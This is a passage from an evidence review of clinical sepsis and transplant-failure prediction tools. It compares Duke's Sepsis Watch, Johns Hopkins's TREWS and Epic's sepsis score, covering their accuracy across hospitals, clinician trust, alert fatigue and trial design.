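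A deep-learning model updates every patient's risk of sepsis each hour. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. (The five-minute interval in the review by Amusa and colleagues applies to these rules, not to the model.) The results go to a rapid response nurse, whose team normally helps with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. The nurse carries a tablet that shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. A black card means the patient meets the sepsis criteria, and red, orange and yellow cards mean high, medium and low risk.

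For every black or red card, the nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician. The nurse moves the card to a treatment list only after the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, and then checks that the staff complete each step.

Duke also chose its threshold differently. Johns Hopkins had decided what share of sepsis cases to catch and accepted the number of alerts that followed, whereas Duke aimed for a high PPV and a workload that one nurse could handle, even if that meant missing more cases. The Duke team put that workload at no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk.

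When alerts go to a nurse first, a true alert can fail with either the nurse or the doctor. At the University of California, San Diego, nurses receive the alerts from COMPOSER and decide whether to involve a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports that they passed on about 55% of the alerts. Duke's nurses had less discretion, but some felt uneasy about calling with so little information and waited for more results to appear in the chart. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) points out that this delay uses up some of the time gained by an early prediction.

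The nurses also did not push back when a physician disagreed. One explained that the physician knows the patient, while the nurse is only looking at a computer screen. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means a nurse's trust in the score could affect treatment only as far as the physician allowed.

Making the calls work took some skill. Nurses grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided shift changes, and opened with a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of Sepsis Watch for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins argue that the tool disrupted working relationships, which people had to repair before it could work as intended. Another hospital could copy the software without gaining these skills or relationships. Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not counting students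 and trainees.

In 2020, Sendak and colleagues reported no patient outcomes. They planned to compare outcomes before and after the tool's launch and to check for overtreatment, because early antibiotics may not help every at-risk patient.

### What built trust and what damaged it

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the Johns Hopkins community hospitals between October 2018 and April 2019. Sandhu interviewed 7 emergency physicians and 8 rapid response nurses at Duke in early 2019. Few of them understood how their hospital's model worked. Some at Johns Hopkins thought TREWS only checked whether each measurement had crossed a limit, as their old alert did.

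The Johns Hopkins clinicians trusted TREWS anyway. They said they had learned what to expect from it by watching it with different patients, and they gave weight to recommendations from colleagues and to studies in patients like their own. They also liked being able to question the developers and ask for changes. They had lost trust in the old alert because it fired repeatedly for patients they had already assessed. Few had time to study features such as the starred measurements, and they did not think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision.

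Duke's developers argue in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) that doctors can trust a system without an explanation of each prediction. Doctors routinely use blood tests without knowing how the laboratory produces the results, as long as they know how accurate the tests are. Duke therefore gave interpretability low priority and focused on local testing and relationships with staff.

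The interviews at Duke suggest a limit to this argument. Physicians sometimes asked the nurse why a patient who looked well was high-risk, and the nurse had no answer. This should have happened less often at the Johns Hopkins hospital, because clinicians there had asked for TREWS to alert only after some sign of organ dysfunction appeared. The doctor could then verify the alert at the bedside. Waiting shortens the warning time, but it may be part of why nobody missed having explanations.

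Duke's nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did, and the two groups also saw different evidence of how well it worked. The nurses saw its successes, because some patients it had flagged later arrived in their own intensive care unit. The implementation team also sent them regular figures on how the programme was doing. The physicians took the calls about false alarms, such as patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and one remembered at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call. Several physicians asked to hear about cases that they had missed and the tool had caught.

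The difference may also have arisen because three of the eight nurses had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven physicians.

The physicians' most specific complaint was about blood cultures, which doctors order when they suspect an infection in the blood. One was ready to bet that a call from Sepsis Watch would follow an hour after every culture they ordered. This is plausible because the developers deliberately included clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, among the model's inputs, which made its predictions more accurate. The score therefore partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and a call that repeats it interrupts the doctor without adding information. TREWS leaves antibiotics out of its medication history but uses clinical notes, where a doctor's suspicions also appear.

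This overlap complicates an audit. If a doctor's suspicion raises the score and the doctor then agrees with the alert, the log will record agreement even though the score did not influence the doctor.

Some Duke physicians also worried early on that they could be sued if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. At Johns Hopkins, several clinicians feared that regulators might use such tools to impose standard treatment against a doctor's judgement. Some worried about their colleagues' over-reliance on the tools, but not their own. One had seen people stop assessing patients once a tool told them what to do.

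Both sets of interviews probably overstate how well liked the tools were. Henry and colleagues recruited people who had used TREWS for at least six months, which leaves out anyone who avoided it. The Duke participants were volunteers whose managers had invited them.

Emergency physicians at Duke thought Sepsis Watch would be more useful elsewhere, since looking for sepsis was already a large part of their work. Yet at Johns Hopkins, emergency clinicians were the most likely to respond to an alert. Both findings can be true, because an emergency doctor may think a tool adds little and still fill in its page because the icon is in front of them and the department has a sepsis protocol to follow.

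### Sicker patients and lower trust

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) asked 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta how their trust in AI depended on the patient. The survey, conducted between February and April 2025, did not concern a particular tool, and only 22 of the clinicians had used AI in their clinical work.

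| Hypothetical patient | Clinicians who would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% |

Darla and colleagues describe this as trust falling as patients get sicker. The data support only a single drop, from stable patients to everyone else, because the other three figures do not differ significantly from one another. In the three-layer model, this is situational trust. The survey cannot show whether this trust is well calibrated, because respondents were not rating any particular score.

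In the Johns Hopkins logs, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient was severely ill. This fits the survey only loosely, because severity did not affect whether they responded to the alert in the first place, so they were still willing to look. A small exercise at Emory suggested the opposite. Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through an invented case of septic shock, and the clinicians were more open to AI advice on the complicated later decisions than on routine first steps such as giving fluids.

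The survey also conflicts with the Johns Hopkins interviews on whether clinicians need explanations. Every Emory respondent rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. The Johns Hopkins clinicians, who had worked with a real tool for months, did not feel they needed to understand its calculations. People may want explanations when they imagine using a tool but have no time for them on a shift. They may also want general information about how developers built and tested the tool, which the Johns Hopkins clinicians valued too.

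In interviews by Darla and colleagues, 10 of 11 clinicians preferred an alert that left them to change the treatment themselves over one that changed it automatically and let them cancel the change. The researchers warn that clinicians may overlook the version they prefer. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Duke's team had concluded years earlier that it was better not to mention AI and never used the term "artificial intelligence" with staff, though this conflicts somewhat with a demand for transparency.

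### What logs and interviews each leave out

The TREWS logs cover 1,965 clinicians, including many who would never volunteer for an interview, and they record habits that people may not notice in themselves. A doctor is unlikely to tell an interviewer that they dismiss more true alerts at night, and time of day is not among the themes that Henry and colleagues found. The logs also show that clinicians dismissed 29% of the promptly evaluated alerts for patients with well-documented sepsis, a rate that nobody could have estimated from the interviews alone.

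However, an alert log doesn't record the reasons for a doctor's response. A dismissal looks the same whether the doctor examined the patient and found another cause or just wanted the icon to go away. A doctor who left an alert unanswered may have seen the icon, gone to the bedside and started treatment without opening the page. At Duke, a decision could depend on the nurse's tone during a phone call and on the doctor's workload. Interviews can recover some of this information, and can also reveal cases missing from an alert log, such as the patients who went to intensive care without a call.

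Neither source shows whether the alerts affected physicians' judgment. The Johns Hopkins physicians said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but did not sway them. They may be right, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, and the log records their opinion only after the alert. To find out, a hospital would have to hide the alerts from a random group of clinicians, as Mayo Clinic did.

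The same gap makes it hard to know whether TREWS led to unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers said that they had no measure of over-prescription and left it for later work. Their analysis of treatment times could not have detected it, because it excluded patients without sepsis, who are the ones at risk of needless treatment. A study of over-prescription could start with the 5,256 patients in the later search who had a confirmed alert but no sepsis. Prescribing records could show how many of them received antibiotics and for how long, but finding out how many would have received them anyway would require a comparison group without alerts.

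## The Epic sepsis score in different hospitals

Johns Hopkins and Duke developed their sepsis tools with their own staff and patients. Many more hospitals use a score that comes with their health record software from Epic Systems. Epic's records cover 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Because so many hospitals use the same score, researchers can compare how well it works in different places, and therefore how much clinicians in each place should rely on it.

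### Version 1 and the Michigan study

Epic released the first version of its sepsis score in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the health record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Tarabichi, a critical care doctor at MetroHealth in Cleveland, reported in the presentation *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (2021) that Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

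Hundreds of hospitals were already using the score when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Across 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the score flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Of those 843 patients, 660 had received antibiotics promptly anyway. The other 183 were treated late, about one for every 38 hospitalisations the score flagged.

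Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it could only have lowered the sensitivity, which was already 33%. The threshold used was also within Epic's recommended range.

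Epic cited the same 183 patients as evidence that the score was useful, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them. Whether 183 is a lot depends on how much work the other alerts create. A retrospective study also cannot show how many of these patients would have been treated sooner.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

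A later study examined why the score worked better in some hospitals than in others, using data from more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the score did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. These factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

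### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Like Duke's model, version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score and set off an alert. In a validation study, that alert looks like a success if it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked how well version 1 performed without this help. They measured its performance on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using three cut-off times.

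| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row are for lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the criteria were met. Before any such order, the PPV was 5%, about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis (4.9%), so an alert at that stage did not help doctors predict who would develop sepsis.

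The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 has other causes too. An earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. It also gives each patient less time to reach a high score, which matters because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. They also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's score. On this rough comparison, the orders explain less than half of the drop in Epic's AUROC.

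Epic's definition of sepsis may have added to the problem. According to Tarabichi, it required a sepsis diagnosis plus either a sepsis-specific order or a completed flowsheet, the form on which nurses record observations. The model learned to predict this six hours ahead. It was therefore partly learning which patients clinicians would treat for sepsis, and clinicians may overlook some of the patients who most need an alert.

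A score that reflects a doctor's own suspicion can also make the doctor too confident. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis and orders antibiotics, which raises the score. If the doctor then treats the higher score as independent evidence and revises the estimate to 50%, the doctor has counted the same suspicion twice. The Epic studies did not measure how often this happens.

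### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis score in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and the results of testing version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

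The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large referral hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little money or insurance. All four had retrained the model locally. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, counting a patient as having sepsis if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

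| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
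| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the score had to flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan but only about 50 at MetroHealth. It ranked patients most accurately at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think the score detects infections that patients already have when they arrive more easily than those they develop in hospital. The two referral hospitals also had sicker patients and more sepsis, which fits the nine-hospital study.

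Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Some of the improvement may come from local retraining rather than the new design. During the study, the alerts came from version 2. If an alert prompts a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch from version 1, which had also sent alerts.

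The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a complete blood count, because version 2 is unreliable in that hour unless those results are available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Version 2 seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found no drop in AUROC when they excluded scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Clinicians' judgement still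 affects the results through the definition of sepsis. A patient whose infection nobody recognised or treated counts as not having sepsis, so a correct alert for that patient counts as false.

Among the cases it caught, version 2 crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. That leaves time for an alert to help, but clinicians might also be able to act sooner without one. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey about treatment than on a busy ward.

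### The same number in different hospitals

The Epic sepsis score ranks patients within a hospital, and what a particular number means depends on the hospital. Dutta and colleagues warn that the score is not a probability, though a clinician could easily read a score of 30 as a 30% chance of sepsis.

A score of 30 is more than twice the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, just above the threshold that did so in Oregon, and below the thresholds that did so at Emory and MetroHealth. A higher score at one hospital does not necessarily mean a higher risk than a lower score at another. In Oregon, 26% of patients who reached 29 had sepsis, compared with 20% of those who reached 35 at MetroHealth.

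One reason is that local retraining gives each hospital a different model, so the same vital signs and test results can produce different scores. The other reason is that sepsis is rarer in some hospitals, which lowers the PPV even when the model ranks patients well. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Even clinicians who judged every alert correctly would act on only 13% of alerts at Michigan, compared with 26% in Oregon.

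If a doctor learns at Emory to worry when the score passes 37 and keeps that rule after moving to Michigan, patients with scores between 14 and 36 will seem safe, although Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch even 60% of its sepsis cases. A doctor who moves the other way may be alarmed by a score of 20, which indicates much less risk at Emory. Both doctors learned from experience with the same product, but the first would rely on the score too little and the second too much.

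The score's performance also varies by department within a hospital system. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 of the score at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing the scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency clinicians therefore have better reason to rely on it than intensive care clinicians.

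Dutta and colleagues also compared three definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC for a whole encounter ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. An alert can be false by one definition and true by another, so a hospital that wants to count how often clinicians followed false alerts has to choose a definition first.

### Alert burden and silencing

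The PPVs in the table of four health systems count each patient once, when the score first crosses the threshold. On a ward, the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can alert staff about the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues therefore also examined every score separately and found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, or 4 to 8 alerts to find one who developed it at any later point in the stay.

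In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison at three hospitals near Boston. They tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations, without local retraining and with a threshold of 25. Counting each patient once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that looked only at the first figures would underestimate how often its staff would see false alerts.

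Many hospitals reduce the number of alerts with a silencing rule, which blocks further alerts about a patient for a set time. Wong and colleagues, who recommend silencing, simulated an eight-hour rule and found that it greatly reduced alerts, though most of the remaining ones were false. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour rule and found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing.

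A rule like this can hide a true alert. For example, a patient arrives at 10 a.m. with a fast heartbeat and sets off an alert, which a nurse reasonably dismisses. At 3 p.m. the patient starts to develop sepsis and the score rises again, but the software sends no alert until 6 p.m. Staff who take the lack of an alert as reassurance will make an omission error. In the Boston data, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. An eight-hour pause in alerts that starts soon after arrival therefore covers much of the period when sepsis is most likely.

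The AUROC of 0.53 probably overstates the harm, because a patient whose alerts are silenced has already come to someone's attention. Allowing a new alert when the score rises much further might avoid some of the problem, but neither study tested this.

### From false alerts to ignored ones

The number of alerts can also change suddenly because the patients have changed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how often version 1 crossed a threshold of 6 before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before and three weeks after that case, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

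Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that alone cannot explain the rise. Even if none of the patients who left had alerts, the share with alerts would have reached only 14% (953 out of 6,634). The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from patients whose scores had risen. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

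False alerts could teach clinicians to dismiss true ones. Version 2 had a PPV of 13% at Michigan, so a nurse there has about a 25% chance of seeing ten false alerts in a row, if alerts are independent. At Oregon's PPV of 26%, the chance is about 5%. A nurse who has seen ten false alerts in a row will expect the next one to be false, and at Michigan that guess would be right 87% of the time. But true alerts look the same as false ones, so a nurse who stops checking will miss the true ones.

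Researchers have measured only some of the steps in this argument.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are false | PPVs at four health systems | Measured |
| Alerts can increase suddenly | Alert counts at 24 hospitals | Measured |
| Staff find the alerts excessive | Nurses' complaints at Michigan | Reported, but not surveyed |
| Staff respond less after many alerts | Logs of TREWS at Johns Hopkins | Measured for a different tool |
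| Staff dismiss true Epic alerts because of earlier false ones | No direct evidence in these studies | Inferred |
| Patients get treatment later as a result | No direct evidence in these studies | Inferred |

The "large burden of alert fatigue" reported in the 2021 Michigan study refers to the number of alerts, not to a change in how clinicians responded. High response rates to TREWS show that clinicians do not inevitably stop answering sepsis alerts, even when most are false.

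### Effects on care

The best evidence that Epic's score can improve care comes from a randomised study of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department. The hospital first ran the score silently for nine months. According to Tarabichi, a threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a PPV of 27% for death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with suspected infection. These figures are much better than Michigan's but describe a different outcome and only emergency patients. In 54% of cases, the alert came before antibiotics and could therefore speed up treatment.

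In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned patients to have their alerts shown to staff or hidden. When a patient in the first group crossed the threshold, a flag appeared on the department's patient board and the software notified a pharmacist. Staff saw the flag but not the score. The results cover 598 patients who crossed the threshold between August and December 2019.

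| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) |

All the differences except the one in deaths were statistically significant. About the same share of each group received antibiotics, so the alert seems to have made treatment faster without making it more common.

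The study cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist. The pharmacists' help probably explains the shorter time from order to first dose, which cannot come from doctors relying on the score because they had already decided to treat when they placed the order. The same staff treated both groups, and they may have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that a patient was safe. If so, hiding the alerts would have slowed treatment in the second group and made the flag look more useful than it was. Staff could equally have become more alert to sepsis in all their patients, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

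In *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi told Contagion that the Michigan researchers had tested the model, whereas the MetroHealth researchers asked, "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?" Both results can be right, because a score that ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital may still help in an emergency department if it prompts a doctor and a pharmacist to look at the same patient sooner.

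Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 emergency visits to two county hospitals in Houston in 2023 and found less encouraging results for version 1. The alert was a pop-up that appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. Its sensitivity for sepsis in the next six hours was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. Among the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

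The Houston researchers conclude that the alert added little, because clinicians were often treating sepsis before it appeared. They also compared the alert with a simulated random one, which had almost the same specificity (95.5% versus 95.3%). When few patients have sepsis, any alert that fires rarely will have a high specificity. The study did not assess whether the alerts changed patients' outcomes, and it had no comparison group of patients without the alerts.

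In response to Kamran's 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the score had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes without increasing their use. The mortality claim matches *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), which compared one centre before and after it introduced the score. Cull and colleagues call their study "hypothesis generating" and ask for more rigorous research. The antibiotics claim matches the MetroHealth study, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found the score did not speed up antibiotics for patients with sepsis.

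*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports a larger before-and-after comparison in one health system, with 86,884 encounters before clinicians could see the score and 14,254 in the four months afterwards. The researchers used the earlier data to predict outcomes for those four months if the score had stayed hidden. They predicted that 1.82% of patients would die in hospital, but 1.21% did, which is about 87 fewer deaths. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%.

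Deaths from all causes were a third lower than predicted, and a sepsis alert is unlikely to have caused all of that difference. In the four health systems that tested version 2, patients with sepsis accounted for only 36% to 54% of hospital deaths. If the proportion was similar here and the alert helped only patients with sepsis, it would have had to prevent about 60% to 90% of their deaths. Other changes in the hospitals or their patients probably contributed. The later period also ran only from late August to late December, so it did not cover a full year of seasonal illness.

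## Trials in which many clinicians did not use the score

Epic's sepsis alerts appear automatically, but clinicians see some other risk scores only if they choose to open them. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) tested a score of this kind for kidney transplant recipients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The score was accurate, but most of the doctors seldom looked at it, and the researchers found no benefit.

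### The kidney transplant trial in Berlin

When a transplanted kidney fails, the patient has to choose between dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. Doctors are supposed to discuss these options early, partly because planning ahead may reduce emergency admissions and the use of dialysis catheters that carry a higher risk of infection. The researchers hoped a high risk score would prompt this discussion.

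The score estimates the chance that the kidney will fail within 360 days. It comes from a model that combines many decision trees, trained on the records of more than 1,500 of the centre's own patients. Doctors could open a tab in the health record to see a graph of the patient's risk over time, with green, yellow and red zones, and some of the factors behind the latest score. The system did not alert doctors who left the tab unopened. When the researchers trained the doctors to use the score, they advised them to consider discussing dialysis or another transplant with high-risk patients.

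Between January and September 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 76 patients with poor kidney function to usual care with or without the score. They had planned for 122, but recruitment was slow and money ran short. Doctors could see the score from the third month, and follow-up ended at 12 months.

The main outcome was whether patients recalled talking with their transplant doctor about treatment after kidney failure. Fourteen of the 36 patients in the score group did (39%), as did 16 of the 40 in usual care (40%). The groups also did not differ significantly in patients' involvement in decisions, distress or need for emergency dialysis. Poor accuracy does not explain these results, because the score's AUROC in the trial was 0.92, although only ten patients lost their kidney.

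Afterwards, the researchers asked the doctors who had treated patients in the score group how often they had used the score. One reported using it at every visit, and the others at 0–30% of visits. The mean was 29%, but that one doctor raised it considerably. If six doctors replied, for example, the other five averaged about 15%.

Some doctors said they didn't use the score because it had no immediate consequence for treatment, or because they saw no need to sort patients by risk. They also said that they lacked time during the visit, that the score was in a separate tab, and that no alert appeared when it was high. The tab seems a weak explanation, since it opened with one click, loaded immediately, and worked like the tab for laboratory results, and doctors are used to opening tabs they need. The researchers had considered alerts but decided against them because several doctors thought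 the score was irrelevant to their daily work.

Another problem, besides low use, was that more patients in usual care had the conversation than the researchers had expected. They had expected 10–15% and hoped the score would raise this to 40–45%, but usual care reached 40% without the score.

The score could also have only a limited effect, because only a high score was meant to prompt a conversation. Its reported sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 83% imply that about 19 of the 76 patients (a quarter) were in the red zone when they joined. If 40% of those patients would have had the conversation anyway, ensuring that all of them had it could have raised the overall rate by about 15 points, half the increase the trial was designed to detect. The possible increase would be somewhat larger if more patients moved into the red zone later.

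With 76 patients, the trial could have missed even a large effect. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in conversation rates is roughly −23 to +21 percentage points.

### How non-use dilutes a trial's result

Trials normally compare all patients assigned to the score with all patients assigned to usual care, whether or not their clinicians looked at the score. This keeps the comparison fair, but patients whose clinicians never open the score receive the same care as the control group, which makes the two groups more alike.

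Suppose a score lowers the rate of a bad outcome from 50% to 40% when clinicians use it. If they use it for 29% of patients, the expected difference between the groups falls from 10 percentage points to 0.29 × 10, or 2.9 points. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the difference, so this trial would need 1/0.29², or about 12, times as many patients as one in which clinicians always used the score. The table assumes two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level.

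| Share of patients for whom clinicians use the score | Expected difference | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | about 385 |
| 60% | 6 points | about 1,080 |
| 29% | 2.9 points | about 4,660 |
| 15% | 1.5 points | about 17,400 |

This calculation assumes that an unopened score has no effect and that nobody in the control group benefits from the score. It also assumes that the score would help the patients for whom clinicians ignore it as much as those for whom they use it. That last assumption is doubtful because clinicians may open a score mainly when they are unsure, which is when it can make the most difference. If so, full use would add less benefit than the table shows.

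The proportional shrinkage is well understood. *The Impact of Adherence to Prenatal Multiple Micronutrient Supplements* simulates trials of 2,000 pregnant women in which the true effect on weight gain was 1.4 points. The average observed effect fell to 1.26 points when 90% of participants took the supplements and to about 0.74 when half did. The random variation in the results stayed the same, so detecting a smaller effect takes a larger trial.

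The Berlin figure of 29% is an average of doctors' own estimates, not the share of patients that this calculation requires. Transplant patients typically came every three months, and one conversation was enough to count. A doctor who opened the score at a random 29% of visits would see it at least once for 64% of patients who came three times (1 − 0.71³). At 15% of visits, the share would be 39%. The dilution in Berlin may therefore have been much less than twelvefold.

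Researchers cannot safely correct for dilution by analysing only the patients whose clinicians used the score, because those patients may differ from the rest. The comparison of high and low adopters at Mayo Clinic has the same problem. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recommends planning a larger trial from the start to allow for a realistic level of non-adherence, or checking adherence partway through and adding patients if necessary.

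When few doctors in a trial read the score, the trial can miss harm as well as benefit. The score could look harmless even if it misled every doctor who read it. The result still shows what happens when a hospital installs a score in a particular way. The Berlin trial gives hospitals little reason to expect much from a score in a tab, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same score could do if doctors used it.

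A Swedish trial allows an estimate of dilution in practice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. In a random half, software marked the patient with the highest risk score. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later proved sickest, or tied for sickest, on NEWS 2, a standard score based on vital signs.

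Dispatchers were correct in 68.3% of situations with the score and 62.5% without it, an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The researchers estimated that the odds ratio would have been 1.56 if dispatchers had always followed the score. That corresponds to about 72% correct, a gain of nearly 10 percentage points instead of 6. Detecting the smaller gain takes almost three times as many cases as detecting the larger one.

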